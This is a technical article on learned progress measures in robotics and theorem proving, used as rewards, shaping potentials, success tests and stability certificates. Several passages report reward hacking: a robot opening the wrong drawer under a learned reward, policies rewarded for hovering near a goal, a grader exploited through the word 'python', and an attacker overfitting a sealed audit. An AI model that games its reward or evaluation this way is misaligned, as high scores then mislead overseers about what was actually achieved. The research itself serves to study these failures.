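# Learned progress measures as certificates and as optimization targets

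## Learned progress measures and the ways they are used

A learned progress measure is a trained function that takes a state of a system, or a partly finished solution, and returns a number estimating how close the system is to its goal. Robotics groups train these functions on video of robots at work, and groups that build theorem provers train them on finished proofs. Some progress measures serve as certificates, meaning that if the number meets stated conditions at every relevant state, the system provably reaches its goal. Others serve as optimization targets, meaning that a training procedure changes how the system acts to make the number as high as possible.

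Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a socket, and a neural network estimates its progress from camera images. On its own, an output of "90% done" shows only that the images resemble those from late in the successful attempts on which the network was trained. It doesn't show that the peg has covered nine tenths of the way or that it will soon be in place, although an observer could read it as either.

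A learned progress measure can track a task closely and still indicate imminent success just before a failure. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict how many time steps remain until a robot finishes its task, and plotted the prediction during one simulated two-armed insertion. The prediction fell to a level indicating imminent success, and then the gripper dropped the peg. It stayed high while the robot held the peg at an angle unsuitable for insertion, and fell after the robot got a better grasp. As the peg was entering the socket, the prediction again indicated imminent success, just before the right hand knocked the socket out of the left hand's grip.

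### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most work on learned progress measures borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In peg insertion, it includes the position and tilt of the peg, the socket and the grippers, and the forces between them. The robot usually gets only an *observation*, such as a set of camera images. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, treat the observation as if it were the full state, and note that this common simplification is not true in general. It fails in the simulated insertion task of Ghasemipour and colleagues, where the camera images did not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket. A network that receives only those images gives the same score to any two states that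 produce the same images, however well it is trained.

An *action* is a motor command, such as a small movement of the gripper. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each observation. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. After each action the robot receives a number called a *reward*, and the policy is trained to increase the total. The simplest reward for the peg is 1 when it is fully seated and 0 otherwise. The *true reward* is the standard people use to judge success, which here is the peg's actual depth rather than a learned estimate of it.

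A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. The total that counts from time t onward, the *return*, is then

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

and the *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 0.90. A value of 0.90 can therefore mean almost certain success ten steps away, or a nine-in-ten chance of success at once. The words "under a given policy" also matter. A half-inserted peg has a high value under a skilled policy and a low one under a policy that tends to jam it, so the correct value of the same state changes as the robot learns.

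Nobody can compute this function exactly for a real insertion, so engineers train a network, called a *critic*, to estimate it. They use the critic during training to assign credit to actions. If its estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after a turn of the wrist, training makes that turn more likely in similar situations. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (Yuan, Li et al., 2026) uses a critic in a related way for plugs, USB connectors and keys. The critic scores several candidate corrections for the same camera view, and the policy learns most from the highest-scoring ones.

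A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements or labelled data to score behaviour, and its score serves as the reward. For the peg, a reward model trained on videos that people had labelled "inserted" or "not inserted" could replace a depth sensor. A critic predicts future reward. When the reward comes from a reward model, the critic learns to predict that model's scores, including their errors.

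### Common forms of the measure

In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the progress measures that roboticists use and found that methods with similar names often solve different problems. Five forms of progress measure recur in robotics and theorem proving.

| Form | Possible reading for the peg | What the reading refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 0.90 | Expected discounted reward from this state, under one policy |
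| Predicted steps to go | 12 | Time until success if the robot acts as in the training data |
| Percentage complete | 90% | Often the share of a demonstration's running time that has passed |
| Probability of success | 0.90 | Chance that the peg is in, or chance that it eventually will be |
| Step score | 0.25 | Judged worth of the most recent step |

Some of these forms coincide under the right assumptions. Without discounting, if the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, the value of a state equals the probability of eventually succeeding, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) explains for agents in text environments. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, also without discounting, the value is the negative of the expected number of steps remaining. The value network of Amin and colleagues uses this second convention, rescaled so that 0 stands for completion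 and −1 for the maximum length of the task.

Percentages are a looser measure, and many robotics groups obtain them by labelling each frame of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time elapsed. A frame at second 18 of a 20-second demonstration is labelled 90%, regardless of the peg's state. This suits insertion poorly because most of the difficulty may come in the final two seconds. Elapsed time also never decreases, but progress can, for example when a robot loses a peg it has already aligned.

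Step scores appear mostly in mathematical reasoning, where a *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. For proof search, *IneqAgent* (2026) prompts a language model to rate one step from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a small credible step and 1 for a complete proof. The prompt includes the output of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, for the model to use in judging whether the claimed progress is credible.

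### Five uses, and the cost of an error in each

The same network can do very different jobs, and an error that is harmless in one can be ruinous in another.

A measure used as a *certificate* has to meet its conditions at every relevant state. For the peg, an engineer could look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero when the peg is seated, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the controller can produce. An undetected violation at a single state can make the guarantee false, because the controller may get stuck there. A low average error over a million test images doesn't rule this out.

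A *shaping bonus* requires less of the measure. The robot still receives its reward for real success, and the measure adds small rewards along the way so that the robot can start learning before its first lucky insertion. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds γ·p(t+1) − p(t) to the task reward, where p is predicted progress. Suppose that p is 0.80, γ is 0.99, and the peg slips. If p drops to 0.40, the robot receives a penalty of about 0.40. If the measure misses the slip and p rises to 0.85, the robot receives a bonus of about 0.04, so training rewards the action that lost the peg. A bonus of exactly this form (potential-based shaping) leaves the best policies unchanged, so in principle the error only slows learning. But a physical robot with half an hour of training time may then never master the task.

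When predicted progress is the *main reward*, no separate reward for real success corrects its errors. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random initial behaviour with a vision-language model's progress estimate as the only reward. It compared perceived success, the highest progress the model predicted, with true success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the estimates, most failures combined high perceived success with low true success. The failures of the group's own purpose-built model were more often of a milder kind, in which the estimates were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models repeatedly gave moderate scores for proximity or alignment without completion, which in the peg task would reward a robot for hovering over the hole.

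Tracking only the success rate can miss an error of this kind. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. This is *exploitation*, also called reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching gain in what it was supposed to track. Here it occurred alongside a real improvement.

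The measure can also act as a *success test* that ends the episode. Ghasemipour and colleagues stop an attempt when the predicted steps to go fall below a small threshold, to avoid collecting long recordings of a robot at rest. A false alarm records a failure as a success and cuts off practice just before the hardest part. On a set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's success test fired on 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and on only 73% of the real successes. A missed success does less harm. It usually wastes some robot time, although a robot that carries on may also undo its success, for example by pulling an inserted peg back out.

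Groups that train success classifiers for insertion spend much of their effort preventing false positives. *PAKT* (2026) describes a training set of about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images per task. The negatives deliberately include incomplete insertions, crooked seating and, for computer memory modules, contact at the wrong slot.

Errors in a learned progress measure do the least harm when the measure only guides a search and something else checks the result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a theorem prover that estimates how many proof steps remain and focuses its search on the branches that look shortest. Lean then checks every finished proof. A poor estimate can waste hours or cause the search to miss a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

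Progress estimates can help guide a search even when they are rough. George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, built a predictor of remaining proof steps that was off by 3.15 steps on average. Adding it to an existing prover improved the share of theorems proved by 3.8% over a baseline of 41.4%. The nearest equivalent for the peg would be a planner that tries many motions in simulation, ranks them by predicted progress, and accepts one only after the simulator confirms that the peg reaches full depth. The simulator could still be wrong about the real peg, whereas Lean's rules define what counts as a formal proof.

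### The question and the evidence

Training a policy to maximize a learned progress score can break the link between a high or rising score and achievement. Before training, the score may correlate with success simply because the two occurred together in the data. Training then makes high-scoring states more common, whatever the reason for their scores, and some of these states may be far from anything in the data. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) already described policies that reach unfamiliar states that a success classifier wrongly labels as successful.

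The damage also depends on whether the policy can find the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic graders for language models, describes a grader with a false positive for the word "python". Training against it cut the share of problems solved on the first try from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a false positive that fired only half the time. The harm from a measure's errors therefore depends more on where they occur and how reliably they are rewarded than on how many there are.

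Theorems provide evidence about every system that meets their assumptions, but they cannot show that a particular trained network does. Algorithms that build a condition into training, and programs that check a finished network against it, can help show this. Their guarantees usually concern a mathematical model of the system, so if the model has the wrong friction, for example, the proof may not hold for the real system.

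Controlled experiments keep a true reward out of training and compare it with the learned score as optimization proceeds. They can isolate a cause, though the setting is often small or artificial. Robot training involves real contact and real cameras, but usually few repetitions; Schroeder and colleagues, for example, ran each of their physical tasks with a single random seed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a better policy at the end of such a run does not by itself show that the measure tracks progress faithfully, because exploration, policy design and the way the robot resets between attempts also affect the outcome. Developers' reports on large training runs and released products cover the scale at which failures affect the public, but they seldom include a comparison run that would identify the cause.

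## Theorems on reward shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the reward on one side of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

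The progress signal was accurate, because the bicycle was getting closer to the goal whenever the rider earned the reward. But the designers turned progress into reward in the wrong way. The theory of reward shaping gives a way to do this that cannot make circling the best policy if it wasn't already.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose a track has four points, A, B, C and D, which a rider passes in that order before returning to A. The goal lies just beyond C, so the moves from A to B and from B to C bring the rider closer, and the other two take the rider further away. At C the rider can continue around the track or leave it for the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Each move along the track carries a penalty of 1, and there is no discounting. The penalties and bonuses come from an example in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

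Without a bonus, a rider starting at A should leave at the first opportunity, for a total of 100 − 2 = 98. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, the direct ride totals 104. But each lap before leaving adds 2, so the total is 106 after one lap and 124 after ten. A rider that never leaves the track collects reward without limit.

The fix is to assign each point a number, its potential Φ, and to reward the rider for each move with the change in potential. Let Φ be 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C, 3 at D and 0 at the goal.

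| Move | Cost | Bonus for approaching | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to D | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| D to A | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +6 | 0 |

The changes in potential cancel over a lap, so the total reward for a lap is again −4. A rider that leaves C for the goal loses the 6 it gained on the way to C, and the total reward for the direct ride is 98, the same as before the bonus was added.

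### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Their setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Take any function Φ of the states and add this bonus to the reward R for each move from s to s′:

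F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal for the reward R + F is then optimal for R alone, and vice versa.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy chooses, in each state, an action with the highest Q. The Bellman equation splits this return into the next reward and everything that follows:

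Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and max picks the best next action a′.

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

   Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

2. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so the subtraction can move inside the max:

   Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

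3. Write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and F for the bonus:

   Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

The last line is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q′ gives the optimal action values in the shaped task. In each state s, Q′ equals Q minus Φ(s) for every action, so the same actions are optimal in both tasks.

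The same subtraction applies to the value of any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves the ranking of policies and the distance of each from the optimum. Without discounting, the theorem needs two further conditions: every policy must eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and Φ must be zero there. (A rider on the track could circle forever, which breaks the first condition, but there the arithmetic settles the matter directly.)

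The proof holds whether Φ is an excellent estimate of progress, random numbers, or a good estimate with its sign reversed. No error in Φ can therefore make a poor policy optimal, which limits the harm that a bad learned measure can do. For the same reason, a good final policy is not evidence that Φ was accurate.

The theorem's protection is relative to the base reward R, so shaping doesn't correct errors in R. If R comes from an image classifier that wrongly detects success when a memory module touches the wrong slot, and touching the wrong slot is the easiest way to earn R, it remains the easiest way after shaping. If R comes from the same learned measure as Φ, the theorem protects only what that measure already rewards.

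How closely Φ approximates the optimal value function affects how fast a learner learns. If the two are equal, an optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero on average and any other action earns less, so the learner can recognize the right action from its immediate reward. Ng and colleagues therefore looked for potentials that approximate the optimal value function. In a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8, they estimated the number of moves still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

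### Bonuses of other forms

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task. For any bonus of another form, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential shaping as the only additive change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics.

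That task need not be the one at hand. On the four-point track, a bonus of 1 for each approaching move isn't a potential difference, but it does no harm, because a lap still has a total reward of −2. If the reward for each move were −0.25 instead of −1, the same bonus would raise the total for a lap to 1, and the rider would circle. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterized all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of each particular task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proved that every non-trivial environment has safe bonuses that their general potential condition excludes. But to use such a bonus, a designer has to know enough about the task to show that the bonus is safe. Robotics groups seldom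 know that much about friction and contact, which is a good reason to prefer the potential form.

### Episodes that end

Training usually consists of finite episodes, and here the guarantee is easy to lose. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because each potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight. The starting term Φ(s_0) doesn't depend on the policy. The end term γ^T Φ(s_T) does. It shrinks to zero in an endless task with discounting and a bounded Φ, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, note that it remains when the task has a final state.

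Suppose a robot has ten steps to insert a peg, with discount factor γ = 0.99. On the last step, it can keep hovering over the hole or attempt the insertion, which succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise drops the peg. Inserting the peg earns a true reward of 1. The progress measure is 0.20 at the start, 0.90 while hovering, 1 if the peg is inserted and 0 if it is dropped.

| | Attempt | Hover |
|---|---|---|
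| True return | 0.37 | 0 |
| End term | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Starting term | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total with the end term | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Total without the end term | 0.17 | −0.20 |

With the end term included, the robot earns more by hovering than by attempting the task. Counting the potential of the final state as zero, whatever the network outputs for it, fixes this because the last bonus then cancels all the potential that the robot has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) adds that the same rule applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer uses the progress network's output for the last camera image, as for every other step.

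### Potentials that change or depend on the action

A learned measure often keeps training alongside the policy, so Φ changes over time. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold if the bonus is γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), with each potential computed when the agent arrives in the state. Suppose a state has potential 0.5 on arrival, and retraining raises it to 0.7 before the next move. The next bonus must still subtract 0.5, or it will not cancel the potential added on arrival. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that this proof does not cover episodic tasks.

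Potentials can also depend on the action, which lets a designer recommend particular actions as well as states. The optimal values in the shaped task are then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. Suppose turning left has a true value of 1.0 and a potential of 0.5, while turning right has a true value of 0.8 and a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so an agent that picks the higher one turns the wrong way. The agent has to add each action's potential back before choosing.

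Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any reward into a potential. Their agent learns Φ as the value function of the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The bonus therefore reproduces the advice. They argued that if Φ started at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and the agent could simply choose the action with the highest shaped value.

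Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the proof. The proof adds back the initial Φ at every moment, which is correct only for the first action; after that, the amount to add back is the current Φ. An agent that chooses by shaped value alone maximizes the base reward plus the advice. Maximizing that sum is what led the bicycle to circle, so supplying the bonus for riding towards the goal as advice would not have stopped the circling.

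Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with bad advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent with converted advice never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, but an agent that added back the current Φ did. When the advice was good, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice, because adding back the latest Φ, which had become more negative in the meantime, discouraged the recommended moves. The researchers then proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged, lets the advice influence the choice of action, and reduces that influence to zero during training.

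### The time needed to learn

The shaping theorem is about optimal policies, and a learner may be nowhere near one when its training budget runs out. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explained what a fixed potential does along the way. Take two learners that keep a table of estimated action values. One starts with zeros and receives the shaping bonus. The other starts with the values Φ(s) and receives no bonus. After their first move, from s to s′ with reward r, both correct their tables in proportion to the same error:

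r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora proved by induction that all later corrections also match if both learners have the same experiences. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values within a state, so with these rules the two learners also behave alike.

A fixed potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites, so a wrong potential does no permanent harm to such a learner. The temporary harm can be severe, though. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. The effect of shaping also depends on the type of learner. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up agents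 that learn a model of their environment.

Even with a perfect potential, an agent can fail to learn in a realistic number of steps. Müller and Kudenko used the exact optimal value function as Φ in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial action values of 0 the agent learned quickly, and with 0.01 it also became stable quickly. With initial values of 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Because the shaped rewards in this grid are never above zero, an agent that starts with values of 1 soon rates every action it tries below the ones it hasn't tried, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. With −1, a mediocre action that the agent tries early can look better than the rest, and the agent keeps repeating it.

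Their remedy is to add b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every non-final state. This shift adds b to the reward for each ordinary step, which can compensate for badly chosen initial values or a constant penalty per step. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so the shift also changes the reward for ending an episode. In a grid with γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step and initial values of zero, the right choice is b = 1, which lowers every non-final potential by 20. Ending the episode anywhere then adds 20 to the reward, even if it ends only because time has run out. Some runs converged very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a spot where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode and did not converge within the training budget.

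Shaping can also penalize slow progress. With γ = 0.99, if a peg's measured progress rises from 0.800 to 0.805, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800, or about −0.003. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous positive potential penalizes small enough improvements in this way. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, but it can mislead an agent early in training, and a robot that acts many times per second makes mostly small improvements.

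Lidayan and colleagues addressed a related weakness. A potential based on the current state falls whenever the agent has to go backwards to succeed. In the Mountain Car task, a weak car in a valley must first climb the opposite slope to build up speed. When they rewarded the car directly for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the reward. With the same distance as a potential, the car did not exploit the bonus, but it learned no faster than with no bonus. The potential that helped was a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

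Such a potential depends on the agent's whole training history, and resetting it to zero after each episode would discard what the agent had learned. Lidayan and colleagues proved that no reset is necessary if the potential is bounded and never decreases. Its total rise is then finite, so for any ε > 0, there is a point in training after which it can rise by at most ε. After that point, the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the true optimum.

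A version of the original theorem also holds for systems that train learning algorithms. A bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it is a difference of potentials over histories. An experiment tested this with two levers, which paid out 10% and 90% of the time, and ten pulls per game. The potential counted the pulls of whichever lever paid out first. The bonus based on this potential helped the system find a good strategy sooner. When the same count was used directly as a reward, the system learned to keep pulling the first lever that paid out, even when it was the one that paid out 10% of the time.

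In harder exploration problems, preserving the optimal policy can do more harm than good. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They tried PIES and two potential-based methods for keeping the bonus from changing the optimal policy, and none did better than the unmodified bonus. Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), outperformed it. ADOPS changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best, so an agent can still earn more total bonus from one action than from another. The guarantee assumes access to the exact optimal values. In practice, ADOPS uses estimates from learned critics, whose errors can affect the final policy.

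### The same measure as potential and as reward

The theorem's protection is easiest to see in an experiment with a poor measure. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had small vision-language models compare pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and judge which was closer to the goal. They trained a network on these judgements and used its output as a potential. They capped the potential at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal would still give a positive net reward when the potential dropped to zero.

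The judgements were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, and always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. Shaping with the potential sped up learning, compared with the goal reward alone, on the five tasks where the models beat that baseline. It also helped slightly on the other two, where the judgements were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also trained agents with an existing method that adds the network's score directly to the goal reward. This method helped about as much with opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

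They then replaced the vision-language model with artificial judgements of known accuracy in a door-opening task. With every judgement wrong, the agents started out worse than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually overtook the unshaped agents, possibly because the misleading bonus also increased exploration. Agents learned clearly faster once accuracy reached 60%. Each setting had 20 runs, compared with five in the main experiments, so this is fairly good evidence that the theorem's protection can carry over to neural networks and finite training, at least in simulated tasks with a reliable goal reward.

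### Rewarding a learner for its own improvement

The cancelling sum is also useful where there is no base reward to preserve. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied agents whose reward at each step is the fall in their prediction error on a fixed audit, a set of test cases that they can't choose, alter or inspect. Over any period these rewards add up to the error at the start minus the error at the end, so an agent can't accumulate reward without improving on the audit. Mittal and Gupta checked this part of the proof in Lean.

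The word "signed" in their title means that the agent loses reward when it gets worse. Without this penalty, the agent can collect reward by going in cycles, as the bicycle did. If its model alternates between an error of 1.0 and an error of 1.5, it earns 0.5 each time it relearns what it forgot. In an experiment with such cycles, the signed rewards added up to −0.07, which matched the slight worsening of the model. With the penalties removed, they added up to 1.42. The result also fails when progress is measured on data that the agent selects for itself, which in one test overstated the improvement about fortyfold.

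Unlike potential shaping, this scheme depends on an accurate measure, because measured progress is the entire reward. A real audit has a limited number of cases, so its error estimate may be off by up to some amount Δ. Total reward can then exceed true improvement by at most 2Δ, one Δ for the starting model and one for the final model, however long training lasts. This limit is useful only if Δ is small for every model the agent could reach, including any that have memorized the audit. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a 24-case audit, its measured progress was +2.39, but its performance on fresh cases got worse by 1.50.

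An agent can overfit the audit even if it sees only the audit's scores. With 200 cases and 8,000 queries, an adaptive attacker raised measured progress 3.24 above true progress, about twice the limit of 1.64 that Mittal and Gupta had set. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample of cases reduced the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores before releasing them reduced it to zero.

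## Theorems on when a function certifies that the goal is reached

The shaping theorem holds for any potential, even one with random values, but whether a function W certifies that the goal is reached depends on how W changes at every step the system can take. Alan Turing proposed the simplest certificates in 1949 to prove that a program eventually stops.

### Ranking functions

Suppose a program stores two whole numbers, x and y, and repeats a loop while both are above zero. On each pass, the user chooses either to subtract 1 from x and add 1 to y, or to subtract 1 from y. The loop must end, even though y can go up as well as down, because 2x + y falls by exactly 1 on every pass. If x starts at 3 and y at 4, then 2x + y starts at 10. Since it can't go below zero, the program makes at most ten passes, whatever the user chooses.

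A function like 2x + y is called a *ranking function*. In general, suppose W is never negative and falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step until the program stops. After n steps, W is at most W(start) − nε. Since W can't be less than zero, the program stops after at most W(start)/ε steps.

The proof needs every part of this definition. If W could be negative, it could fall forever. If there were no fixed ε, W could fall by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the program could run forever while W approached a limit. If W failed to fall at even one state, the program could get stuck there, or it could cycle through that state forever, with W rising there by as much as it fell elsewhere.

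For programs without randomness, *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) describes ranking functions as a sound and complete method, meaning that every program with a ranking function always stops (soundness) and every program that always stops has one (completeness). If each state has only one possible successor, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function with ε = 1. Learned predictors of steps to go, such as the one Ghasemipour and colleagues trained for robots, approximate a function of this kind, but the approximation may not fall at every step. LeanProgress's predictions were off by about three steps on average, while the exact count falls by one at each step.

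### Lyapunov functions

A physical system often approaches its goal ever more closely without arriving exactly, so a fixed decrease per step is too much to ask near the goal. Lyapunov functions replace it with a weaker condition. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collected the main theorems for systems that move in separate steps. Let the goal be the state 0, and let f(x) be the state that follows x under a given controller. The conditions on a continuous function V are

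V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state except 0

If these conditions hold, the goal is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that a system that starts close enough to the goal stays close to it and converges to it.

V must be positive because some functions decrease even as the system moves away from the goal. If x doubles at every step, for example, −x² decreases every time. V must also strictly decrease, which rules out a system that circles the goal at a constant distance, since its squared distance stays the same.

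Continuity of V replaces the ε required for a ranking function. Suppose V levelled off at some value c above zero. The state would then remain in a band at some distance from the goal, where a continuous V has a smallest fall, m, greater than zero. Repeated falls of at least m would eventually take V below c, so it can't have levelled off there.

These arguments apply the inequality at each state along the system's path, so the conditions must hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, known as an *invariant set*. Engineers often use the set of all states where V is below some level. Because V only falls, the system stays in this set, provided that the whole set lies inside the area where the conditions hold and no single step can jump out of that area. For a guarantee from every starting point, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the goal. Otherwise the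 state could drift away forever while V kept falling.

### Supermartingale certificates

If a robot's grip can slip at random, no useful function falls on every step. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Proofs that a random system reaches its goal usually require a stronger condition. W must have a lower bound, and its expected value must fall by at least ε at every step before the goal, although individual steps may still raise W.

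*Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) illustrates this with a race. A tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per step. At each step the hare stays put with probability 1/2, and otherwise jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The hare gains 2.5 units per step on average and the tortoise gains 1, so the expected gap shrinks by 1.5 per step. The race could go on forever, because the hare could stay put every time, but the hare overtakes the tortoise *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1.

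The proof adds ε back for every step, giving Y = W + nε after n steps. The expected value of Y still never rises, and Y has a lower bound, so by a standard theorem it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If the race never ended, W = Y − nε would fall without limit, contradicting W's lower bound.

The certificate also limits the average length of the race. The hare can finish at most 9 units ahead, so the gap plus 9 is never negative. This sum starts at 39 and falls by 1.5 per step on average, so the expected number of steps is at most 39/1.5 = 26.

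Failing to find a certificate of this form doesn't prove that a random system fails to reach its goal, because some systems reach it almost surely but have no such certificate. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a walker who starts at 10 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability until falling below zero. The walker gets there with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite. No certificate exists, because a steady expected fall of ε would make that time finite. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) reports that for random programs with countably many states and no outside choices, ranking functions of this type exist exactly when the program ends in finite expected time. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) proves a more general rule, which applies to every program with such a certificate.

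### Exact value functions that certify nothing

A value function that also served as a certificate would be useful, because many reinforcement learning methods already train a critic. In control, the value function is usually the total discounted future cost. If the cost is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, so is the value function, as a Lyapunov function must be. Without discounting, the value function also falls at every step by the cost just incurred. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the value function of a deterministic policy is a Lyapunov function under stated conditions on the cost and the values.

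With discounting, the value can rise even when it is exactly right. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) showed how stability depends on the discount factor. In a simple example from the paper, the state is a single number x. At each step the controller chooses u, the next state is 2x + u, and the cost is x² + u². If the controller does nothing, x doubles each time.

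The optimal value function is Px², where P is the positive solution of

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

and the optimal controller multiplies x by 2/(1 + γP) at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Optimal value | Factor per step | x after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.236x² | 1.382 | 25.4 |
| 1/3 | 3x² | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.562x² | 0.719 | 0.037 |

The system converges if and only if γ is above 1/3 (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*).

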